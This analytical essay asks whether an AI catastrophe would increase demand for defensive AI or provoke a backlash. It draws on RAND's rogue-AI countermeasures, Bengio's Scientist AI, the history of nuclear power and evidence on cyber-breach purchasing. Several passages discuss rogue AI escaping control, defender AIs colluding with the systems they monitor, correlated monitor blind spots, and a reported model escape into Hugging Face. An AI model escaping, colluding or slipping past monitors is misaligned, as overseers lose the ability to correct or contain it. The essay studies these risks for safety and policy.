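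RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three things the United States might do, alone and at short notice, to stop a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might protect the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another option is to try to shut down the internet, which would cripple society and probably not work completely.

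The remaining option is to use AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply across the world's computers and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would track it down and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but still highly speculative.

This is weak support, because the alternatives are poor. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and he thinks that plans agreed with other countries before a crisis could make better options available. He concludes that prevention matters most, since there may be no reliable remedy. His study does not show that another AI is the answer to a rogue AI.

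The hunter/killer also has a problem, because it must be capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, since a defender could be too weak to win without the rogue AI's independence but could become a second rogue if given it. He sees one possible solution, which is for a government to give its own AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on computing power from machines it broke into. If that advantage is large enough, the defender can win even with restrictions on it. Governments that believed this would have a reason to build more data centres before any disaster.

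An emergency could also lower the standard of safety that people accept. Vermeer would prefer the digital vermin to have an off switch but treats it as optional, partly because cleanup might have to come second. People who had just lost control of one AI might then release another that they couldn't reliably stop.

Some attacks would defeat even a friendly and capable AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that secretly prepares and releases a lethal, highly contagious virus. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but trials and manufacture would take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime. The claim that the same ability finds and repairs weaknesses is much more plausible for software than for human bodies, because a software repair can reach millions of machines in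 a day. Buterin's air filters look like a better defence against such a virus, because they can remove it from a room before anyone has identified it.

### Defenders with the attacker's faults

The main objection to fighting rogue AI with AI is that the defender may have the same faults as the attacker. Developers train the leading models on much the same human writing, then reward the behaviour they want. If this process gives one model unintended goals, it may do the same to the model meant to stop it. Bengio and colleagues think collusion is especially likely between copies of one system, or between a system and its improved successors, because they would probably have the same goals. Even without collusion, a shared blind spot is enough for the defence to fail.

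A second AI can add far less protection when its errors are related to those of the AI it checks. Suppose an AI agent attempts something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, and the checker misses one danger in 100. If their errors are unrelated, one dangerous act gets through in every 100,000 tasks. If whatever leads the agent to attempt these acts also leads the checker to approve them, nearly all get through, and the rate stays close to one in 1,000. An owner who paid for a hundredfold improvement then gets almost none, and may not find out until something goes wrong.

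The objection is weaker when the attackers are human criminals. A bank that uses AI to find security flaws in its software doesn't need to trust the model much, because its engineers can test each repair before installing it. This is a good reason to keep the argument about misuse separate from the argument about loss of control, although the companies that sell AI defence have little incentive to separate them.

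One reply is to use a defender from a different developer. Hugging Face did this, more by necessity than by design, when it used a Chinese model to investigate OpenAI's agents. The defender is then less likely to have the same faults as the AI it defends against, but this doesn't help much if the faults come from training methods that nearly all developers use. Another reply is to use narrow tools with little independence, which have less scope to pursue goals of their own. These may be good enough to check code, but Vermeer's doubts about the hunter/killer apply fully to them against a superintelligence.

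Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, has proposed a different kind of defender, which he calls Scientist AI. It would only explain what it observes and estimate how likely things are to be true, whereas an ordinary AI agent acts to achieve a goal. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. Because it would have no goals, it would have no reason to help the agent get a harmful action approved.

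Bengio's non-profit LawZero set out a formal case for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the two main ideas. The training would teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims and biases. It would also reward the system for explaining the world well, but never for the effects of its answers, so the system would have no incentive to manipulate anyone. The formal paper argues that, under its stated assumptions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

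This is the most serious reply to the shared-faults objection, because it changes the training that would have caused the faults. But LawZero says that its case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor, and in July it was still proposing experiments to test its assumptions. The 2025 plan also proposed adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term, and these would start with whatever faults the models already had. Bengio and colleagues suggest that one Scientist AI could check another when the stakes are high, which should catch occasional errors but not a design flaw they share.

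Moreover, a guardrail protects people only from AI whose owners have chosen to fit one. It could make a loss of control less likely, but it can't stop a rogue AI that is already running on other people's computers. Even Bengio and colleagues, who criticise the race towards superintelligence, acknowledge that a safe superintelligent agent may eventually be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, since treaties and regulations can reduce the danger but not remove it. They would first use Scientist AI to help find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely, and they don't think it should be built by today's methods.

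Timing may decide whether the proposal matters. Introducing an interview with Bengio, Wiblin (2026) reported that Bengio now believes an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the approach might be less sound in practice, and that frontier AI is advancing so fast, at such expense, that Scientist AI could arrive too late. Bengio also worries about the pace. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, he said that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use, and that it was up to policymakers to act. If they haven't acted before a disaster, frightened buyers will have to choose from the defensive AI systems on sale at the time, most of which will probably have been trained in much the same way as the system used in the attack.

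## The view that disaster would turn people against AI

Frightened buyers might also refuse every AI system and press their governments to stop companies from building stronger ones. People who expect this can point to nuclear power, which grew fast in rich democracies until one disaster and then almost stopped growing. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, about 20 new reactors a year came into service in the 15 years before the explosion at the Chernobyl plant in April 1986, and five years after it the figure was four.

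Nuclear reactors, like AI, had rich and powerful backers. If Chernobyl was enough to stop reactors despite that support, an AI catastrophe might stop frontier models. It therefore matters how much of nuclear power's decline the accident caused and how public fear turned into policy.

### Reactor building after Chernobyl

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimated how much the yearly change in the number of operating reactors fell after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. They compared each country with its own average so that big builders such as the United States would not distort the result. Two further versions of the estimate account for a country's income, or for a trend already under way there.

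| Change in reactors added per country per year | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further adjustment | −0.30 | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| Allowing for income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Allowing for each country's own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

The average democracy had been adding about one reactor a year, so a fall of 0.7 to 1.2 in that rate eliminated most or all of its growth. Other countries slowed much less, and in the simplest version of the analysis they didn't slow at all. Since democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, their slowdown was enough to flatten the world total.

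These figures probably overstate Chernobyl's effect. The whole world learned of the accident within days, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, and the figures also include the effects of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s. Reactors also take years to build, so the number that opened in 1988 depended largely on what utilities had ordered long before. Csereklyei (2013) points out in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* that construction starts had already dropped from 1977, after an oil crisis pushed up interest rates and slowed the growth in demand for electricity. American utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, but the number of operating American reactors kept rising until Chernobyl, presumably because companies were still finishing reactors they had already started.

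Many of the missing reactors would have had no customers anyway. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that by 2016 the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors. Scientific American calculated that about 500 would have met average demand in 2016.

Chernobyl still seems to have had an effect of its own. Csereklyei studied reactor capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, controlling for energy consumption. Capacity under construction responds to events sooner than the number of reactors in operation. Of the three serious accidents she tested, only Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, and in some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that the slowdown in democracies came from longer construction delays, which can begin the day after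 an accident.

Three Mile Island, which released little radiation and caused no known deaths, had no such worldwide effect in Csereklyei's data, though it did lead to a referendum in which Swedes voted to phase out nuclear power. An AI accident of similar severity might likewise change policy in only one or two countries.

### Who made use of the fear

Coal and oil producers stood to gain if nuclear power stalled. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40 percent relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle, although the estimate is imprecise. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, mainly on close votes. There was no such link before the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make more speeches against nuclear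 power, while those sponsored by other unions did not. The miners' members showed no new interest in health or clean air, so a general concern for public safety is unlikely to explain the change.

This finding gives reason to doubt that AI would face the same backlash. Unions and professions that AI threatens might play the role the coal miners did, but no industry as rich as the oil companies would profit as directly from a halt to AI. The companies with the most to spend on AI lobbying mostly want to build it.

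Governments could also stop reactors without banning them. The United States passed no law against nuclear power, yet no company there began a new reactor for about 30 years after Three Mile Island. Regulators often added requirements during construction, which made costs hard to predict, and since the 1980s companies around the world have abandoned 90 unfinished reactors. Some academics hope regulation could stop AI in a similar way. Commenting on Soares's 2022 post (published as So8res), LawrenceC reported their argument that investors fund AI research because they expect enormous profits, and that heavy regulation could destroy that expectation. LawrenceC doubted it, partly because the US government wants to stay ahead of China and would be reluctant to hold back its own companies.

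### Germany after Fukushima

About 250,000 Germans protested in the days and weeks after the March 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The government, which had recently agreed to let its newest reactors run into the 2030s, took eight older ones offline almost at once. By May it had decided to close all 17 by 2022.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what replaced the electricity from the first ten reactors to close. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to predict each power plant's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and similar factors, then ran it with and without the closures. The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours of the replacement, extra net imports 10.2 and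 gas 8.3. The closures raised carbon dioxide emissions from power plants by 13 percent, and the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year.

Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12 billion a year, most of it from those deaths. When they estimated the deaths using data from air-pollution monitors instead of the plants' reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell by about half. In the journal version published two years later, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), they lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion, which they still considered far more than the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents.

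Germans continued to support the nuclear phase-out, with more than 81 percent in favour in a 2015 survey. Deaths from coal smoke were hard to notice because they happened one at a time and nobody could say which ones the smoke had caused, whereas everyone had seen Fukushima. The public's lasting support for an expensive decision is some of the best evidence for the view that disaster brings restraint. A halt to AI could also cause harm that is hard to see, such as medicines going undiscovered. But if a country also gave up AI defence, and hackers then broke into its hospitals, people would notice within days.

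Germany was unusually well prepared to phase out nuclear power in 2011. Its protest movement dated from the 1970s, and ministers could return to a plan for a complete phase-out that an earlier government had negotiated. Germany also had coal plants available. Qian found that the nuclear slowdown after Chernobyl was stronger in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which suggests that people turn against a technology more readily when they have a substitute.

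### What the backlash left in place

After Chernobyl, democracies mostly stopped building new reactors but kept the old ones. According to Makarin and colleagues, reactors built before the accident ran past their planned retirement dates, and plants of that age were more likely to have accidents. Fear of meltdowns thus left many people living near more dangerous reactors than they would have otherwise. A ban on training new AI models after a disaster might have a similar effect if banks and hospitals kept using their existing models, with whatever faults had caused the disaster.

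The backlash has also faded. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. Italy closed its last reactor in 1990, but in June 2026 its lower house passed a law to help bring nuclear power back. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) lists both changes, along with Microsoft's 20-year contract to buy the output of the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island when it restarts, probably in late 2027. In October the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, named AI data centres among the reasons he expects nuclear power to grow (ABC News, *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*, 2026).

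An energy crisis also helped nuclear power in 2026, when many governments confirmed or strengthened their nuclear plans after the war in the Middle East disrupted oil and gas supplies. By mid-year companies were building nearly 90 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, the most in more than 35 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026).

Green (2026), in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, counts 411 operating reactors, 27 fewer than in 2002, and notes that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has halved since 1996. Eighteen Japanese reactors are still in long-term outage, 15 years after Fukushima. Green is a critic of nuclear power, but his figures are compatible with the construction boom, since reactors under construction don't yet produce electricity. The nuclear backlash therefore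 lasted for decades in some places before a need for energy weakened it. Even a temporary halt of that length would be an enormous success for people who want time to make AI safe.

### Weapons that states have given up or kept from others

Governments have also restrained some weapons that they had military reasons to want. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, and states have destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons under inspection.

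The nuclear case usefully resembles AI in that the work has been hard to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so governments can probably detect large projects and interfere with them, though this could change. A finished model is much harder to control than a bomb, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. Nuclear restraint also left the leading powers armed, and it may be weakening. Grossi reported in October that more countries, which he did not name, were said to be discussing acquiring nuclear weapons.

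Chemical weapons are a poor analogy for AI. LawrenceC pointed out that gas failed to break the trench stalemate of the First World War even when armies used it on a massive scale. It remained useful mainly for terrorising weaker opponents, so the major powers gave up little by renouncing it, and they could then enforce the ban on smaller countries with some success. Chemical weapons fit Sandberg's rule that things are easy to ban when few people want them, as does human cloning, which Sotala thought was also on Sandberg's list. AI doesn't fit the rule because, as LawrenceC noted, it is extremely profitable, while many of the weapons that states failed to ban were expensive to maintain.

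However, a disaster could change what governments want. The commenter Mau guessed that a conspicuous warning shot would give the United States and China strong reasons to discourage risky AI work. They could do so without becoming less ambitious, as long as they believed that the most dangerous systems threatened their owners as well as their enemies. Gas never posed as great a threat to the major powers that had it.

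### Restraint by AI companies

A narrower version of the view depends on companies rather than governments. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, commented on So8res's post that he was unsure whether warning shots would occur, but hoped that if they did, they would change the behavior of companies already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who held much the same view, thought a warning shot would also help advocates of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques, though it could not replace those techniques.

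Companies might respond to a disaster by moving staff into safety work. This is more plausible than a global ban, because a few executives can change a company's plans in a week. But it would hardly be a backlash, because the company could keep training stronger models, and if the safety work succeeded, it would have a more trustworthy product to sell. The move would also do little about developers who don't share the concern, including some who publish open-weight models.

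Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland both put rough numbers on the hope in 2022. Larsen's 80 percent chance that a warning shot would make civilisation more careful was the middle step of three:

- A warning shot occurs: less than 10 percent.
- If it does, civilisation puts more resources into alignment and advances capabilities more cautiously: about 80 percent.
- If both happen, the change is enough for somebody to build and deploy aligned AI before a catastrophe: about 70 percent.

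Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of less than 5.6 percent (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70). Larsen thought OpenAI was then much more worried about misuse than accidents, and that a warning shot would correct this and lead it to move most of its resources to alignment. He guessed that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities and 30 on alignment. Habryka, who had offered to bet against him, did not believe that 30 people at OpenAI were trying to stop AI from killing everyone.

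Lifland's total was 0.66 percent. The totals understate the disagreement between the two, because Larsen thought a warning shot unlikely and Lifland thought it likely. Assuming a warning shot happens, Larsen's chance of success rises to 56 percent and Lifland's only to about 0.9 percent (0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05), a difference of more than sixtyfold. Most of the difference comes from how hard each thought it would be to make AI safe. Larsen expected the extra effort to be enough more often than not, whereas Lifland thought that even a good plan, fully carried out, had only a 5 percent chance of turning a doomed future into a good one. Both offered these figures as quick guesses.

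The first event on both lists, a warning shot, has arguably now occurred. OpenAI's escaped model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which counts if the term includes alarming events that kill nobody, though Larsen may have meant something larger. There is less evidence for the later steps. The AI company employees' letter on pacing AI fits Larsen's prediction that researchers would change their minds, but signing a letter is much easier than moving most of a company's staff to alignment work. The letter asked for support in developing ways to pace AI, which suggests that the plan Lifland wanted safety advocates to have ready did not yet exist. Bills and company proposals followed, but nobody yet knows whether any of this will be enough to make AI safe.

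### What emergency plans would have governments do

People who have planned for an AI emergency do want governments to begin by restraining AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers how the US government should respond if a model began to escape human control, if a foreign state stole a powerful model's weights, or if users bypassed a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, the warning sign is AI that speeds up AI research so much that its developers can no longer keep up. The paper recommends that, within 48 hours of detecting this, the government halt further development of the dangerous system, secure the weights, and bring together experts on AI and national security.

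On theft, Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention, since the government would have few options afterwards. It could lock down the data centre, warn off the suspected attacker or disrupt the attacker's hacking operations.

Researchers had made these proposals, but the government had not adopted them. In 2024 its National Preparedness Report didn't cover AI, and Wasil and colleagues asked the government to write plans, decide in advance what would trigger them, and hold drills. A year later, Barnett and Scher of MIRI still listed a suitable emergency plan as an open research question, along with how to learn the right lessons from an emergency. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development whenever governments decide to. This would do for AI roughly what the earlier phase-out plan did for Germany, although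 it would have to work in many countries at once.

The later steps look much less like restraint. Wasil and colleagues expect the United States would probably nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with China. If the two countries could verify each other's compliance, they might limit some kinds of AI by treaty or develop it together in a single cautious project. If not, the United States might develop powerful AI in its own national project while trying to keep chips and research from China. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and loss of control from such a project as high. A disaster could therefore lead a government to take dangerous AI away from companies and, within a few months, start building more powerful AI itself.

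### A billion users

Supporters of this view also have to explain why people would treat AI like nuclear reactors when more than a billion people use AI directly. A student or an accountant would notice immediately if they lost an AI assistant, but when Germany closed its reactors, the lights stayed on and most people couldn't tell whether their electricity came from uranium or coal.

Familiarity may also reduce fear. Csereklyei describes research in which people rated nuclear power as both dreaded and unknown, which made it seem far more dangerous to them than to experts. She also cites evidence that people tend to view nuclear power more favourably in countries that have nuclear plants. Similarly, someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years may find it hard to dread, even after a different AI system has caused a disaster.

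The best reply is that a backlash need not take anything away from these users. After Chernobyl, democracies kept their old reactors and stopped building new ones, and a government could likewise let people keep today's models while forbidding companies to train stronger ones. Few users would miss a model they had never tried, but the companies would lose a great deal, because they have spent heavily expecting to sell it. They could also put their case to voters in a way no reactor builder could, through products that more than a billion people already use.

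## What buyers did after cyberattacks, software failures and mass shootings

Voters and governments decided what happened to nuclear power after Chernobyl. Much of the demand for AI will instead come from customers, who can decide for themselves to buy more or less of it the day after a disaster. There is a fair amount of evidence on how customers have responded to earlier harms, some of it about companies that were hacked and some about people who bought guns after a mass shooting.

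### How much a frightened company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should pay to protect its data. Their model has four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing more on security.
- L, the potential loss, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks.
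- z is the extra money the company spends on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent it.

With no extra spending, the company expects to lose vL. Spending z cuts the expected loss to SL, so the company should choose the z that maximizes (v − S)L − z. This means it should keep spending as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

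Whether more security spending is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the probability of a breach. One formula Gordon and Loeb considered for that probability is S(z, v) = v^(αz+1), where z is the amount spent in dollars, v is the probability of a breach with no spending, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.00001, each $100,000 spent multiplies the probability by v. For a company with v = 0.5, the first $100,000 cuts the probability to 0.25 and the second to 0.125. For a company with v = 0.9, the first $100,000 cuts it only to 0.81.

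The best spending is where the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss, which means −αL ln(v) × v^(αz+1) = 1. Solving for z gives

z* = ln(−αvL ln v) / (−α ln v)

or zero if that comes out negative. The results for L = $1 million are:

| Chance that an attack succeeds, with no extra spending | Expected loss, with no extra spending | Best spending | Chance that an attack succeeds afterwards |
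|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $200,000 | $73,000 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $179,000 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | $800,000 | $260,000 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | nothing | 0.90 |

A company that learns it is more vulnerable than it thought should spend more on defence, up to a point. In this example, spending peaks at about $268,000 when vulnerability (v) is 0.76, then drops steeply and reaches zero just before 0.9. The most vulnerable company spends nothing because its first $100,000 would prevent only $90,000 of expected loss.

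Protecting a highly vulnerable company looks hopeless only under some formulas. Gordon and Loeb also tried a family of formulas, including S = v/(αz+1), under which highly vulnerable companies are easier to protect. With the same α and L, a company with v = 0.9 should spend $200,000, and more vulnerability never justifies spending less. They did not establish which formula describes real security, so the collapse in spending is only a possibility.

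Fear of a bigger loss also affects spending differently from fear of a weaker defence. If the potential loss doubled to $2 million for the company with v = 0.9, which should spend nothing under the first formula, it should now spend about $607,000. AI can raise L by making attacks more frequent, and v by making them more likely to succeed. A company that mainly notices the rise in L would buy more protection, while one that mainly notices the rise in v might give up on protection.

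The model is a better guide to ordinary crime than to catastrophe. Under both formulas, a company should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss, but Gordon and Loeb assumed that the company cares only about average outcomes. They excluded catastrophic losses because a company facing ruin would pay extra to avoid it. The model also treats security spending as a single sum, without distinguishing whether a company spends its $179,000 on AI, staff or better locks.

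### What companies bought after a breach

The most detailed evidence on real purchases comes from *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, by Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026). In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The study matched each of 102 American organisations that had publicly disclosed such an attack in 2019 or 2020 with an organisation of similar size in the same line of business that had not reported one, then compared the security products both groups had in 2018 and 2022.

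The main concern was the breadth of a company's security products, because a company with four firewalls may still have no way to recover its files. One measure of breadth was how many of five basic functions the products covered: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding and recovering. Another was how many of four core product types the company had, such as firewalls and software that controls who can log in.

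| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 | Extra rise among the attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Core product types, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| All product types, out of 12 | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Security products in total | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | about 1.5 |

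The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last is not and could be due to chance. Victims clearly filled gaps in their defences, but it is less certain that they bought more products overall than they would have anyway. The total also rose about two-thirds as much at organisations that had reported no attack, so a simple before-and-after comparison of victims would have exaggerated the effect.

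The comparison could also miss part of the effect. Hajizada and colleagues mention research showing that Finnish security managers tend to copy what other companies buy. If a ransomware attack on one hospital frightens a nearby hospital into buying a firewall, the comparison counts the second hospital's purchase as part of the general trend, even though the attack caused it. A disaster that everybody hears about, like Chernobyl, would leave no unaffected group to compare with.

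Hajizada and colleagues also report that victims shifted towards the largest suppliers and towards "platform" suppliers, which sell several types of security product. This finding is weaker than it looks because they used logarithms, which give great weight to an organisation that goes from no such products to one. Without logarithms, the average number of products from the largest suppliers rose from 2.29 to 7.57 among victims and from 2.73 to 7.06 among the others, so victims added about one more. For platform suppliers, victims added about a third of a product more. On both measures, victims started behind the others and ended slightly ahead.

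Some of the money went to hiring. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) examined how breaches affect hiring because researchers knew little about it. According to Hajizada and colleagues' summary of the later published version, breached companies took on more IT and security staff. Hiring these staff is a substitute for buying more technology, though they will probably want software too.

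Wang and colleagues (2025) found that companies spent more on IT after a breach but started fewer new IT projects. Researchers at Warwick Business School found that companies typically invested less in research and development for up to five years after an attack, and paid lower dividends, according to SDM's *Study Shows Cyber Attacks Have Lasting Impact on How Firms Are Run* (2019). If AI developers reacted in the same way to a breach of their own systems, a disaster could increase the use of AI while slowing work on more capable models. But nearly all the companies in these studies were victims that happened to use computers, and an AI developer depends far more on its research than a typical victim does.

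Surveys of companies' spending plans suggest weaker demand. IBM's annual study of data breaches found that only 49 percent of the organisations it covered planned to invest more in security after a breach. *Only 49% of companies to increase cyber budget after a breach* (Leyden, 2025) called this a significant fall and reported that boards were increasingly resigned and hoping that AI would bring some relief. This sounds like the case in the Gordon-Loeb model where systems are too vulnerable to be worth protecting, but a board might also decline to spend more because it already spends plenty. According to Hajizada and colleagues, Shaikh and Siponen (2024) found that companies were more likely to raise their security spending if the breach had been expensive or if an outsider had discovered it.

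Companies hit by an attack tend to buy more protection than they otherwise would, though many don't plan to and the increase is modest. These studies can't show how victims treat a supplier whose product was at fault, because most ransomware victims blame the criminals. Some customers of Microsoft and CrowdStrike have had good reason to blame the supplier.

### Microsoft after the SolarWinds attack

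In late 2020 Americans learned that Russian state hackers had stolen data from federal agencies, including the one that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The hackers had secretly altered software updates from SolarWinds, the company the attack is named after, and had also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. According to ProPublica, a Microsoft engineer had warned about the flaw for years, but managers had dismissed the warnings.

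Many federal employees used Microsoft's G3 licence, which lacked security features that might have alerted agencies to the break-in. Microsoft reserved those features for the G5, which cost nearly 60 percent more, and had spent years trying to persuade agencies to upgrade, with little success. After the break-in, Senator Ron Wyden called on the government to reconsider its dependence on Microsoft before giving the company more contracts.

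The government became more dependent on Microsoft. In August 2021, after President Biden asked technology companies for help, Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services. Its consultants would install the G5's security features at federal agencies, which could use them free for up to a year. Eight former employees who had worked on the offer told ProPublica that Microsoft expected agencies to start paying when the year ended, because removing the software and retraining everyone would be expensive. Every Defense Department customer that accepted, including all the military services, upgraded and began to pay when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023, as did many civilian agencies.

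The SolarWinds case meets the conditions for a genuine example unusually well. Microsoft's product was implicated, purchases of the G5 rose well above their earlier trend, and both sides agree that the attack was the reason. A former sales leader called the aftermath a "golden window", and Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, said that agencies had wrongly thought they were well protected until the attack.

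Fear alone was not enough, however. A few months before the summit, Microsoft had offered agencies a free year of a tool for investigating attacks, and Faehl admitted that fewer had taken it up than the company had hoped. The agencies were presumably just as frightened then as in August. The main differences were that the second offer covered far more and that Microsoft sent people to install it. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, explained that customers often don't use free software because installing it and retraining staff is a nuisance.

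It is also unclear how much the government's total demand for security software rose. Microsoft's salespeople advised agencies to cancel rival products because the G5 would make them redundant. Sondhi said that a typical upgrade could replace half a dozen or more other suppliers. Agencies bought more from Microsoft, the supplier implicated in the attack, but some of that money had previously gone to suppliers that had nothing to do with it.

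Microsoft says it was answering an urgent request from the administration, that agencies were free to choose other suppliers, and that agencies kept the upgrades because they worked. The Defense Department says it tested products from several suppliers and needed the features. ProPublica's account of Microsoft's motives rests largely on unnamed former employees, and Sondhi now works for a competitor. Nobody disputes the purchases, though, and they matter more here than the motives. Buying the features may have been sensible for an agency that had been blind to attacks without them, whoever was to blame for leaving them out.

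In 2023 Chinese hackers exploited other Microsoft security lapses to read the emails of senior American officials, and a federal review board called the company's security culture inadequate. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the Pentagon was nonetheless seeking to expand its use of Microsoft products. A CyberScoop article sharply critical of Microsoft's licensing argues that the company's security failures repeatedly become opportunities for growth. Biden eventually responded to the dependence created by the 2021 deal with an executive order, which ProPublica described as addressing the fallout.

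ProPublica has since drawn the parallel with AI. In 2025 the Trump administration arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, and ProPublica warned agencies to be wary of such bargains. An AI company whose model had been involved in a disaster could make a similar offer, with engineers to install its defensive tools in hospitals and ministries that couldn't otherwise afford them. The open letter of August 2026 asked AI companies for this kind of help. Such an offer might be the fastest way to protect those hospitals and ministries, but they would then rely on that company's AI for years.

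### CrowdStrike after its own faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world, including those of airlines and hospitals that had bought the company's software to keep their computers running. No attacker was involved, whereas Microsoft's customers had been able to blame the Russians.

Very few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. The company told investors that in the first full quarter afterwards it kept 97 percent of its subscription revenue from existing customers, barely less than before. It persuaded some of them to stay by offering packages of extra products and flexible terms, which were still reducing its revenue by $10 million to $15 million a quarter a year later. New business suffered more. The best measure of this is net new recurring revenue, the yearly income added by new subscriptions and upgrades minus the income lost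 to cancellations. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that it rose 73 percent to $265 million in the quarter to October 2025. That implies only about $153 million a year earlier, so part of the growth was recovery from the outage.

Sales had clearly recovered by then, and CrowdStrike (2025) had already described a "reacceleration" in the quarter to July. The figures for the last quarter in the table below come from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

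| Quarter ending | Yearly recurring revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Net new recurring revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $4.66 billion | 20% | $221 million |
| October 2025 | $4.92 billion | 23% | $265 million |
| July 2026 | $5.84 billion | 25% | $333 million |
| October 2026 | $6.26 billion | 27% | $419 million |

Existing customers also bought more. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August 2026 that it was keeping a larger share of its customers' spending, but gave no percentages. Just over half of its subscribers used six or more of its products. The company still lists the 2024 outage first among the risks to its business.

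Investors have been even more forgiving than customers. CrowdStrike's shares fell sharply after the outage, but in November 2026 the company offered $43.9 billion of its own stock for Zscaler, a company that protects networks. The deal would leave CrowdStrike's existing shareholders with 84.1 percent of the combined company, according to Inquisitr's *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler in about $43.9 billion stock deal* (2026). Those terms value CrowdStrike at roughly $230 billion, compared with a little over $80 billion just before the outage. Its shares fell more than 8 percent in reaction to the deal before trading opened on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026).

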